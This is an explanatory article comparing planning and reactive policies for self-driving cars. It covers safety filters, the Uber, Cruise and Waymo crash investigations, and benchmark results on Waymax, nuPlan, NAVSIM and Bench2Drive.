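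The filtered car still does more than react. A predictive filter predicts an action's consequences and uses them to decide whether to allow it, which is planning by the test used earlier. Even the RSS rule contains a small hand-written model of two braking cars. The guarantee requires a prediction, but it does not require a learned world model or reward maximisation.

### What a planner adds to a filter

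A planner can account for the filter's limits before reaching them. Suppose a policy has learned from human drivers to follow 30 metres behind the car ahead at 20 metres per second, but the filter requires 43 metres. The filter brakes whenever the policy gets too close, and the policy accelerates again once the gap is long enough. A planner with the same rule among its constraints would hold a steady distance slightly above 43 metres.

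The filter also intervenes late because it is designed to change the policy's actions as little as possible. If a policy drives towards the fallen tree, the filter lets it continue until braking is the only option left. A planner that looks further ahead might have changed lanes two seconds earlier. Braking this late may satisfy every safety constraint but still be unpleasant for the passenger and surprise the driver behind.

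Developers can reduce conflicts between a learned policy and its safety filter without using a planner. Wabersich and Zeilinger intend the policy to train with the filter in place, so it can learn which actions the filter allows. A policy could also take the required distance as an input, as Gigaflow's policy does with reward weights. The planner's remaining advantage is that it adapts immediately when engineers change the filter's rules.

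Planning can also make a filter less reliable, because search finds errors in filters as well as in scorers. Suppose a filter wrongly approves one dangerous manoeuvre in 200, so a policy that proposes one has a 0.5% chance of getting it approved. A planner that has 100 such manoeuvres with high scores and submits each in turn until one passes has about a 39% chance, assuming the filter's errors are independent. If the planner and the filter use the same world model and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither accounts for that pedestrian, so the filter gives the pedestrian no extra protection.

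### Filters over learned models

For a pendulum, engineers can write down which states are safe. For a car that sees through cameras, many dangers are hard to express in formulas, and researchers have begun to build filters inside learned world models. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the usual method, which comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. A network learns a safety value $V$ for each of the world model's internal states $z$. In its basic form,

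$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\big\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the present distance from failure and $f$ is the world model. A negative value means that the system will fail whatever it does. The car that is 5 metres from a pedestrian at 10 metres per second has not hit anyone, so $\ell$ is still positive, but $V$ is already negative if it can't swerve. The filter blocks actions that lead towards such states and substitutes a learned safe action.

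The network learns $V$ from imagined futures, so it inherits the world model's mistakes. In one example in the 2025 paper, a robot was heading for a failure in a situation unlike its training data, but the world model predicted that it would jump from the danger zone to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions approves the action, and the paper reports that it can miss even kinds of failure it has learned about. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the assumed model can also make older predictive filters fail, and they propose a recovery mechanism that steers the system back to where the filter works.

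The UNISafe method treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, and it detects them by measuring how much the predictions of an ensemble differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies a predictive filter to neural networks that output probabilities.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that becomes more or less conservative depending on the world model's prediction errors. At each step, the filter compares the internal state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new observation. It calculates a radius from these errors and uses the lowest safety value among all states within that radius of the prediction.

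The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a statistical method that makes few assumptions about the errors. The program begins with a target, for example that 5% of errors may fall outside the radius. It sets the radius from past errors at a level $\alpha_t$, where a lower level means a wider radius, and updates the level after each step. In the usual form of the method,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.05 - m_t)$$

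with $m_t = 1$ if the last error fell outside and 0 if it didn't. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and every other step raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one step in twenty is a miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 5% even if the errors change over time.

This guarantee covers the radius, not collisions. At ten decisions a second, a 5% miss rate means one miss every two seconds on average, and the misses may cluster just when a pedestrian steps out. The radius grows only after the model has been wrong, which may be too late. While the pedestrian is hidden behind the van, the model's predictions match what the car observes, so the radius does not grow. The safety value the program looks up within the radius also comes from a network trained on the same model's predictions.

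### Three wrong predictions on real roads

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
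| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | One or the other of these |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's way |
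| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could no longer determine that she was moving sideways. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left and would have needed about 40 to stop. Uber said its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

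A conflict between driving software and safety systems made things worse. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was inactive while Uber's software drove. Uber officials said the two were incompatible, Streetsblog reported. A safety filter can help only if its false alarms are rare enough for the developer to leave it on.

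A filter that relied on the same tracking might not have helped either. For most of those five seconds, Uber's software placed a stationary object or a vehicle in the neighbouring lane, and RSS-style rules would not have required the car to brake for one there.

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. The software's prediction relied on the assumption that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear along, so it was wrong when the bus slowed down. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to the company's account in The Robot Report. Cruise updated the software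 in all 300 affected systems.

The Cruise car gave more weight to its memory of the bus's hidden front section than to clear evidence that the visible section was slowing. The RSS distance rule would have needed only the position and speed of the bus's rear end, but a filter would still have had to get these from sensing rather than from the faulty prediction.

In December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards through Phoenix, at an angle that left it sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car touched the same pickup. Neither contact caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles and attributes the risk to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation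 mismatch" between the two trucks.

The two Waymo collisions with the same badly towed pickup show why engineers can't treat the cars in a fleet as independent. If every car runs the same model, an unusual object can cause the same error in all of them. An error bound that holds around nearly every vehicle on the road may then fail repeatedly around such an object.

All three systems explicitly predicted other road users' paths. If an end-to-end network that outputs only a trajectory misjudged a bus, there would be no prediction to report as wrong, so recalls of this kind can't show whether planners crash more often than reactive policies.

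### What regulators ask for

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA (2020), the US road safety regulator, require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated driving systems. The recommendation concerns how a company manages its tests and doesn't favour planning over reacting. That focus is sensible, given that Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash.

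NHTSA's recall form likewise has fields for the defect, risk, cause and remedy, whatever kind of software is involved. Cruise and Waymo both described the faulty prediction under "defect" and marked the cause as "not reported". A regulator can learn from these forms that the software misjudged a bus or a towed pickup, but not whether the developer had ever claimed a limit on such errors or how often the cars exceeded it.

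To rely on an RSS-type guarantee, such as that of the 43-metre rule, a regulator would need data on how often cars brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, how quickly the automated car responds, and how accurately it measures distance in rain. The regulator would need the same data whether a planner or a reactive policy proposes the actions.

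## Driving results of planners and reactive policies compared

Researchers mostly compare driving systems on four public benchmarks. These differ in what the system receives as input and in whether other road users respond to the car:

| Benchmark | Input | Task | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | Positions of road users, lanes, traffic lights | Drive through a nine-second recorded scene | Repeats its recorded movements, unless researchers supply a policy for it |
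| nuPlan | Positions of road users, map | Drive through a recorded scene | Repeats its recorded movements or follows a car-following rule |
| NAVSIM | Camera images and other sensor data | Output one four-second trajectory | Repeats its recorded movements (first version) |
| Bench2Drive | Camera images and other sensor data | Drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator | Responds to the car |

Recorded traffic can't respond to the car, which can make its driving look worse or better than it is. If the car brakes beside the van earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. If the car cuts in where the human did, the recorded driver behind always makes room. A planner that predicts other people's reactions well gains no advantage in such a test.

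Each benchmark also has its own score. Waymax results usually give the average distance from the human's recorded track, and the share of scenes with a collision or a departure from the road. On Bench2Drive, the driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, and the success rate counts the routes that the car completed successfully. NAVSIM's first version computes

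$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

where $NC$ stands for causing no collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for keeping enough time to a possible collision, and $C$ for comfort. The first two terms multiply everything else, so a collision can reduce the score for a scene to zero, however far the car got.

### The same system with and without search

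Comparing one system with and without search leaves fewer differences to explain than comparing two separate systems. *Dream to Drive* tests planning within one system and reports almost no effect. Imagining eight trajectories instead of one gave a gain of 3 millimetres, lowered the share of scenes with a collision from 6.45% to 6.43%, and raised the share in which the car left the road from 2.22% to 2.24%.

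The candidates were nearly alike. The policy can represent six alternative actions at each moment, but one usually ended up with 99% of the probability unless Nachkov and colleagues added a training term that encourages variety. Even choosing whichever of 32 complete drives came closest to the human's track reduced the reactive policy's error only from 1.81 to 1.74 metres.

The one-step horizon must also have limited the gain. Two accelerations that differ by 1 metre per second squared lead to positions only 5 millimetres apart after a tenth of a second, so the reward model has to rank the candidates by tiny differences. The reward model also learned from the same target as the policy. The policy was trained to get close to the human's next position, and the reward model predicts how close each action will get. It can filter out some random variation in the policy's actions, but it would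 not flag a pedestrian that the policy had failed to account for.

DSS, the later planner from the same group, got much larger improvements. It searches in a simulator that computes vehicle motion exactly. In one experiment, Nachkov and colleagues gave the planner the human's recorded path and had it minimise the distance from that path:

| DSS setting | Distance from the human's track | Scenes with a collision | Scenes in which the car left the road |
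|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2.98 m | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| Eight rollouts, no gradients | 1.07 m | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| One rollout, with gradients | 0.46 m | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Eight rollouts, with gradients | 0.18 m | 1.5% | 3.5% |

The improvement from 2.98 to 0.18 metres shows that the search works as an optimiser. It is weak evidence about driving, because the planner knew the human's next position, while the policy knew only the final one. One would also expect fewer collisions from following the recorded path closely, since the surrounding traffic repeats the movements it made around the human.

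In a second experiment, the planner received the final position but not the recorded path, and minimised only the predicted probability of colliding or leaving the road. With eight rollouts of one second each, the average distance from the human's track fell from 2.99 to 1.28 metres, and the share of scenes with a collision fell from 13.8% to 4.4%. The share in which the car left the road hardly changed, from 7.8% to 7.6%, although the planner was also minimising this risk. With four rollouts, planning two seconds ahead instead of one reduced the distance slightly but increased the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 6.4% to 7.8%.

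### A weak baseline

These gains look less impressive beside the group's own earlier work. The reactive policy in *Dream to Drive* that also received the human's final position did better than the full DSS planner on all three measures:

| System, given the final position | Distance from the human's track | Scenes with a collision | Scenes in which the car left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS policy alone | 2.99 m | 13.8% | 7.8% |
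| DSS with planning | 1.28 m | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Earlier reactive policy | 0.60 m | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Both papers use Waymax with validation scenes from the same dataset. The earlier policy drove better than the DSS policy even without any route information, staying within 2.32 metres of the human on average.

Nachkov and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but their training method may explain it. Like the earlier policy, this one has six alternatives for each action. During training, the program uses the simulator to find the alternative that would bring the car closest to the human's next position, and trains only that one. This keeps the alternatives different, which helps a search, but on the road the policy has no way to identify the best of the six.

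DSS takes the mean action when it uses one rollout but samples actions at random when it uses several. Adding rollouts therefore changes how the car chooses its actions as well as adding a search. If the car could either brake hard or keep its speed beside the van, the mean action would be gentle braking, which may be worse than either. This could explain why four rollouts without gradients cut the distance to the human's track from 2.99 to 1.60 metres, even though the objective doesn't include that track, while gradients without extra rollouts cut it by less than a centimetre. Driving with one randomly sampled action at a time would separate the effect of sampling from the effect of search.

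PiDT, another reactive policy, also complicates the ranking. Its training directly penalised collisions and leaving the road. It had a collision in 1.9% of scenes and left the road in 3.0%, both well below the rates for DSS with planning, but it strayed 6.99 metres from the human's track on average. Nachkov and colleagues argue that this distance matters more because it reflects humanlike pacing and turning, though the collision rate probably matters more to pedestrians.

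### Where search helps most

In a test where other traffic responds to the car, RaWMPC drove much better with its planner than without it. Its success rate fell from 70.5% to 31.0% when its proposal network drove alone, though that network had been trained to supply candidates for a planner. When Sun and colleagues let the planner look only one step ahead, its driving score was 57.85, lower than the 61.35 the proposal network achieved without any planning.

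TOAD's results come from planners whose designers had built them to drive without the additional search, so those baselines are stronger, though the gains measure search over a learned score rather than planning with a full world model. On NAVSIM-v2, which adds harder scenes and more measures, TOAD helped the weakest planners most. Six planners started almost 20 points apart, and with the search they all finished between 49.0 and 56.3. Putting the same-system results side by side gives a similar picture:

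| System and test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| RaWMPC, Bench2Drive | 61.35 | 88.31 |
| iPad with TOAD, NAVSIM-v2 | 34.7 | 49.8 |
| DrivoR with TOAD, NAVSIM-v2 | 54.6 | 56.3 |
| DrivoR with TOAD, NAVSIM-v1 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| DriveZero, average of six evaluations | 93.01 | 93.57 |

The scales differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, search adds a lot to a network that drives badly on its own and little to one that drives well, partly because a system already at 94.6 out of 100 can't gain 15 points. Part of iPad's gain also comes from something other than search. TOAD gave it DrivoR's scorer, and re-ranking iPad's existing proposals with that scorer raised the result to 45.6. Searching for new trajectories added the remaining 4.2 points.

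The gain also depends on the search method. On DrivoR, with the same scorer and limits, Xu and colleagues gained 1.7 points with the cross-entropy method, 0.5 with gradients and none with MPPI, which made a single update.

### What the rankings show

On Bench2Drive, planners stand both near the top and far down the table that Sun and colleagues published in February 2026:

| System | How it chooses | Driving score | Success rate |
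|---|---|---|---|
| RaWMPC | Compares imagined futures | 88.31 | 70.5% |
| HiP-AD | Reacts, after learning by imitation | 86.77 | 69.1% |
| SimLingo | Reacts, after learning by imitation | 85.94 | 66.8% |
| Raw2Drive | Reacts, after reinforcement learning with a world model | 71.36 | 50.2% |
| WoTE | Compares imagined futures | 61.71 | 31.4% |

RaWMPC's success rate is 1.4 percentage points higher than HiP-AD's, a difference of about three of the 220 routes. If every route were an independent trial, two equally good systems would often differ by four points by chance. Testing both systems on the same routes reduces this noise, but the lead is still too small to be strong evidence that RaWMPC is better.

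The two planners in the table are almost 27 points apart, many times the gap between RaWMPC and the best reactive system. Whether a system compares imagined futures is therefore a poor predictor of how well it drives. RaWMPC also learned by driving, and sometimes crashing, in CARLA, the simulator used for the test, while HiP-AD learned from recorded driving. We can't tell from the ranking whether HiP-AD would improve with the same practice or whether RaWMPC's lead comes entirely from planning.

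RaWMPC scored 91.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, the best result in its own paper's table. Xu and colleagues list higher scores for systems that rate proposed trajectories without predicting a separate future for each. DriveSuprim scored 93.5, RAP-DINO 93.8 and DrivoR 94.6. Adding TOAD's search raises DrivoR's score to 94.7, just below the 94.8 scored by the human drivers in the recordings.

DrivoR with search nearly matches humans on this score, even though it collides and leaves the drivable area more often. The humans have perfect marks for collisions and for staying on the drivable area, but only 87.5 for progress. DrivoR with search gets 99.0 for collisions, 99.3 for the drivable area and 91.8 for progress. Its extra progress therefore makes up for collisions in about one scene in a hundred, or roughly one every seven minutes, since each scene lasts four seconds. NAVSIM selects demanding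 scenes, and the recorded traffic can't avoid the car, so this isn't an estimate of how often DrivoR would crash on a road.

On NAVSIM-v2, DrivoR with search scores 56.3, the highest of the learned systems, and DriveFuture scores 55.5. The program PDM-Closed scores 56.6, but it receives the true positions of everything around it.

### PDM-Closed and AdaptiveDriver

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner without any neural network. It generates 15 proposals by combining several target speeds with small sideways shifts from the lane's centre. It simulates each proposal, assuming that other road users continue at their present speed, and drives the one that scores best under a set of hand-written rules. On the usual nuPlan validation scenes, it scored about 93 out of 100 when the other traffic repeated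 its recorded movements and about 92 when the traffic responded to the planner's car, far ahead of the learned systems of the time.

AdaptiveDriver, which Arun Vasudevan and colleagues presented in 2024, gave such a planner a better model of other drivers. A network uses each driver's behavior over the last few seconds to estimate, for example, how closely that driver tends to follow the car ahead. The planner then simulates traffic that behaves accordingly. On a set of hard nuPlan scenes in which other traffic responds to the planner's car, AdaptiveDriver improved on earlier work by 2%.

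For a few years, results like these were a good argument for planning at test time, but the test conditions were unusually favourable to it. Both planners received exact positions, so neither had to detect pedestrians in camera images. In nuPlan's responding mode, a car-following rule controls the other cars, and AdaptiveDriver predicts their motion with a rule of the same type. Few planners on a real road can have a world model that resembles their surroundings so closely.

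### Reactive policies at their best

Reinforcement learning has since removed most of PDM-Closed's lead. In 2025, Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL, a reactive policy, with a simple reward for progress along the route that shrinks or stops when the car breaks a rule. On the same nuPlan scenes, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with responding traffic, and it ran about ten times as fast as earlier methods. Like PDM-Closed, it received exact positions, so the comparison mostly concerns decisions rather than perception.

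The Gigaflow policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues is stronger evidence still. It set new records on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In its own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but that figure depends on how the simulated drivers behave, and drivers that all run versions of the same policy may be easier to drive among than people. The benchmark results are more convincing because the policy trained without any human recordings. They show that a network can learn a great deal of foresight in training and then drive without searching.

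A reactive policy can also be trained inside a world model. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy that comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software, trained in a learned simulator, where the policy's own mistakes affected what happened next. The company then put such a reactive policy into its product. Its use on real roads shows that the training method carries over from the simulator, but not that the policy could drive safely alone, because a human has to supervise the product.

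Developers can also transfer a planner's choices into a reactive policy. *WPT* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a large teacher policy and a smaller student policy together with a world model. The teacher proposes several trajectories, and a reward model scores each against the predicted future for resemblance to human driving, safety, progress and comfort. The student outputs a single trajectory. It learns to match the teacher's internal planning features and to produce trajectories that would earn rewards similar to the teacher's in the predicted future. After training, the developers remove the teacher and the world model.

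WPT reached a driving score of 79.23 in a closed-loop test. According to Jiang and colleagues, the student keeps most of the improvement and runs up to 4.9 times as fast. RaWMPC, by contrast, lost 27 points when its proposal network drove alone, but that network had learned to propose ten trajectories for another part of the system to choose from, while WPT's student had learned to output the one the car will follow. The contrast suggests that much of the apparent benefit of search at test time may depend on how much effort went into training the policy to drive without it.

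### Whether a planner needs rollouts

In *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) question whether a car has to predict a future for every candidate trajectory. Their system, RFWorld, processes the scene once and stores the result in a shared memory laid out like a top-down map. It then scores 1,024 candidate trajectories by reading the memory around the points each one passes through.

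During training, a small extra network has to reconstruct from this memory what the street will look like at eight future moments, so the memory has to contain information about where things are going. RFWorld skips this reconstruction on the road. It never predicts what would follow from a particular candidate, so it counts as reactive by the test used earlier, although its designers call it a world model.

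Wang and colleagues switched the two parts of the design on and off and measured the NAVSIM score:

| | No training on future scenes | Training on future scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the world-model network | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| With the world-model network | 88.4 | 90.5 |

RFWorld's world-model network slightly lowered the score unless it was trained to predict the future. Predicting more future moments in training raised the score steadily, from 89.5 with two to 90.5 with eight. Learning to predict clearly helped RFWorld, even though it makes no explicit predictions while driving.

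RFWorld also beat WoTE, which rolls out a future for each candidate. With 1,024 candidates, RFWorld scored 90.5 and WoTE 88.7. Wang and colleagues think that errors build up over WoTE's rollouts. This is plausible, but the systems also differ in other ways.

Doing without rollouts is also easier in NAVSIM than on a real street. RFWorld's memory depends only on what the car has observed, so every candidate trajectory is scored against the same future. This is correct in NAVSIM's first version, where other vehicles move the same way whatever the car does. On a real street, the driver behind might brake if the car merges early but not if it waits. The shared memory could still contain information about how that driver would react, and the scorer could learn to use it, but this test doesn't reward this.

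The advantage almost disappears on Bench2Drive, where traffic responds to the car. RFWorld's driving score was 62.38, compared with the 61.71 that Sun and colleagues list for WoTE, and both systems completed 31.4% of the routes. Wang and colleagues report that RFWorld leads the systems in their table, but the next best scored 59.90, and the table omits HiP-AD and RaWMPC, which score about 25 points higher.

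### How long each method takes

Planning has a reputation for being slow, and published timings support this only for some methods. They come from different graphics processors, so only figures from the same paper are directly comparable:

| Method | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RFWorld, 1,024 candidates | RTX 3090 | 37.5 ms |
| WoTE, 1,024 candidates | RTX 3090 | 49.2 ms |
| DSS, eight rollouts of one second | RTX 3090 | About 137 ms per plan |
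| DrivoR without search | A100 | 102.6 ms |
| TOAD on DrivoR, five rounds | A100 | 1.9 ms extra |
| Gradient search on DrivoR, ten steps | A100 | 99.7 ms extra |

The figure for DSS is calculated from the 4.1 seconds it needs for a nine-second scene, during which it plans 30 times. This is fast enough to keep up with traffic, but the 4.1 seconds do not include the time a real car would need to recognise its surroundings.

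Rollouts add surprisingly little to WoTE's computing time. It rose only from 37.0 to 49.2 milliseconds when the number of candidates went from 256 to 1,024, because a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. With 1,024 candidates, RFWorld is 11.7 milliseconds faster, enough time for a car at 10 metres per second to travel 12 centimetres. RFWorld's saving in training is more substantial, as it needed 8.7 gigabytes of graphics memory and WoTE needed 33.9.

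TOAD adds little computing time to DrivoR because the slow step, processing the images, happens only once. The search reuses the result and reruns only a small scoring network. On a planner with no suitable scorer, TOAD has to process the images a second time. This takes about 100 milliseconds, and a search of 100 rounds adds up to 20.4 milliseconds. Total times for the planners that Xu and colleagues tested ranged from 105 to 783 milliseconds. At 10 metres per second, the car travels almost 8 metres before the slowest combination responds, more than the 6.25 metres it would need to stop under hard braking. Most of that time goes into the original planner and the image processing, so removing the search would barely reduce the delay.

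These figures also don't cover planners that generate video of each possible future, which takes far more computation. A car's on-board computer may be slower than either processor in the table.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The size of the image-processing network can affect a system's score more than the choice between planning and reacting. Wang and colleagues list NAVSIM scores for several systems that use the same fairly small network. GoalFlow scores 85.7 in their list and 90.3 in Sun and colleagues' table, while Hydra-MDP scores 86.5 in their list and 90.9 in Xu and colleagues' table. Larger image networks probably explain most of these differences. Both differences are over four points, which is more than RaWMPC's lead over the next system in either of its own rankings.

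Other differences are harder to see in a table. The route-conditioning results showed that systems given the human's final position have an advantage over those given only a direction. Some systems output steering and braking directly, while others output a trajectory for a separate controller to follow. RFWorld's controller on Bench2Drive, for instance, limits the throttle to 55%. A scorer may also have learned to predict the measures that make up the benchmark's score. DrivoR's scorer did, which helps it on NAVSIM whether or not it improves driving elsewhere.

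A test of planning itself would use the same recordings, simulator, sensors, image network, route information and controller for every version. It would compare a planner with two reactive policies. One would learn from the start to drive without a search, with as much practice and as many simulated crashes as the planner's world model had. The other would learn to imitate the finished planner. Without these two policies, a comparison can repeat the problem with DSS and RaWMPC, whose reactive versions had learned to propose candidates for a search.

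A fair comparison would also have to account for computation. A planner uses extra computation at every decision, while a policy could use it for longer training or a larger network. The researchers would have to set a response time that all versions must meet and report how much computation training each version took.

The traffic would have to respond to the car, but follow different rules from those in the planner's world model. Otherwise, the planner's forecasts would be unrealistically accurate. Some scenes should be unlike anything in training, as in RaWMPC's rain test, because advocates of planning expect it to help most there.

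Bench2Drive has 220 routes, but researchers would need roughly 17,000 independent routes for each system to detect a true difference of 1.4 percentage points in success rate around 70%. Running both systems on the same routes would lower that number, perhaps considerably. Researchers should also report collisions separately from progress, so that faster arrivals on other trips can't offset hitting a pedestrian in a combined score.
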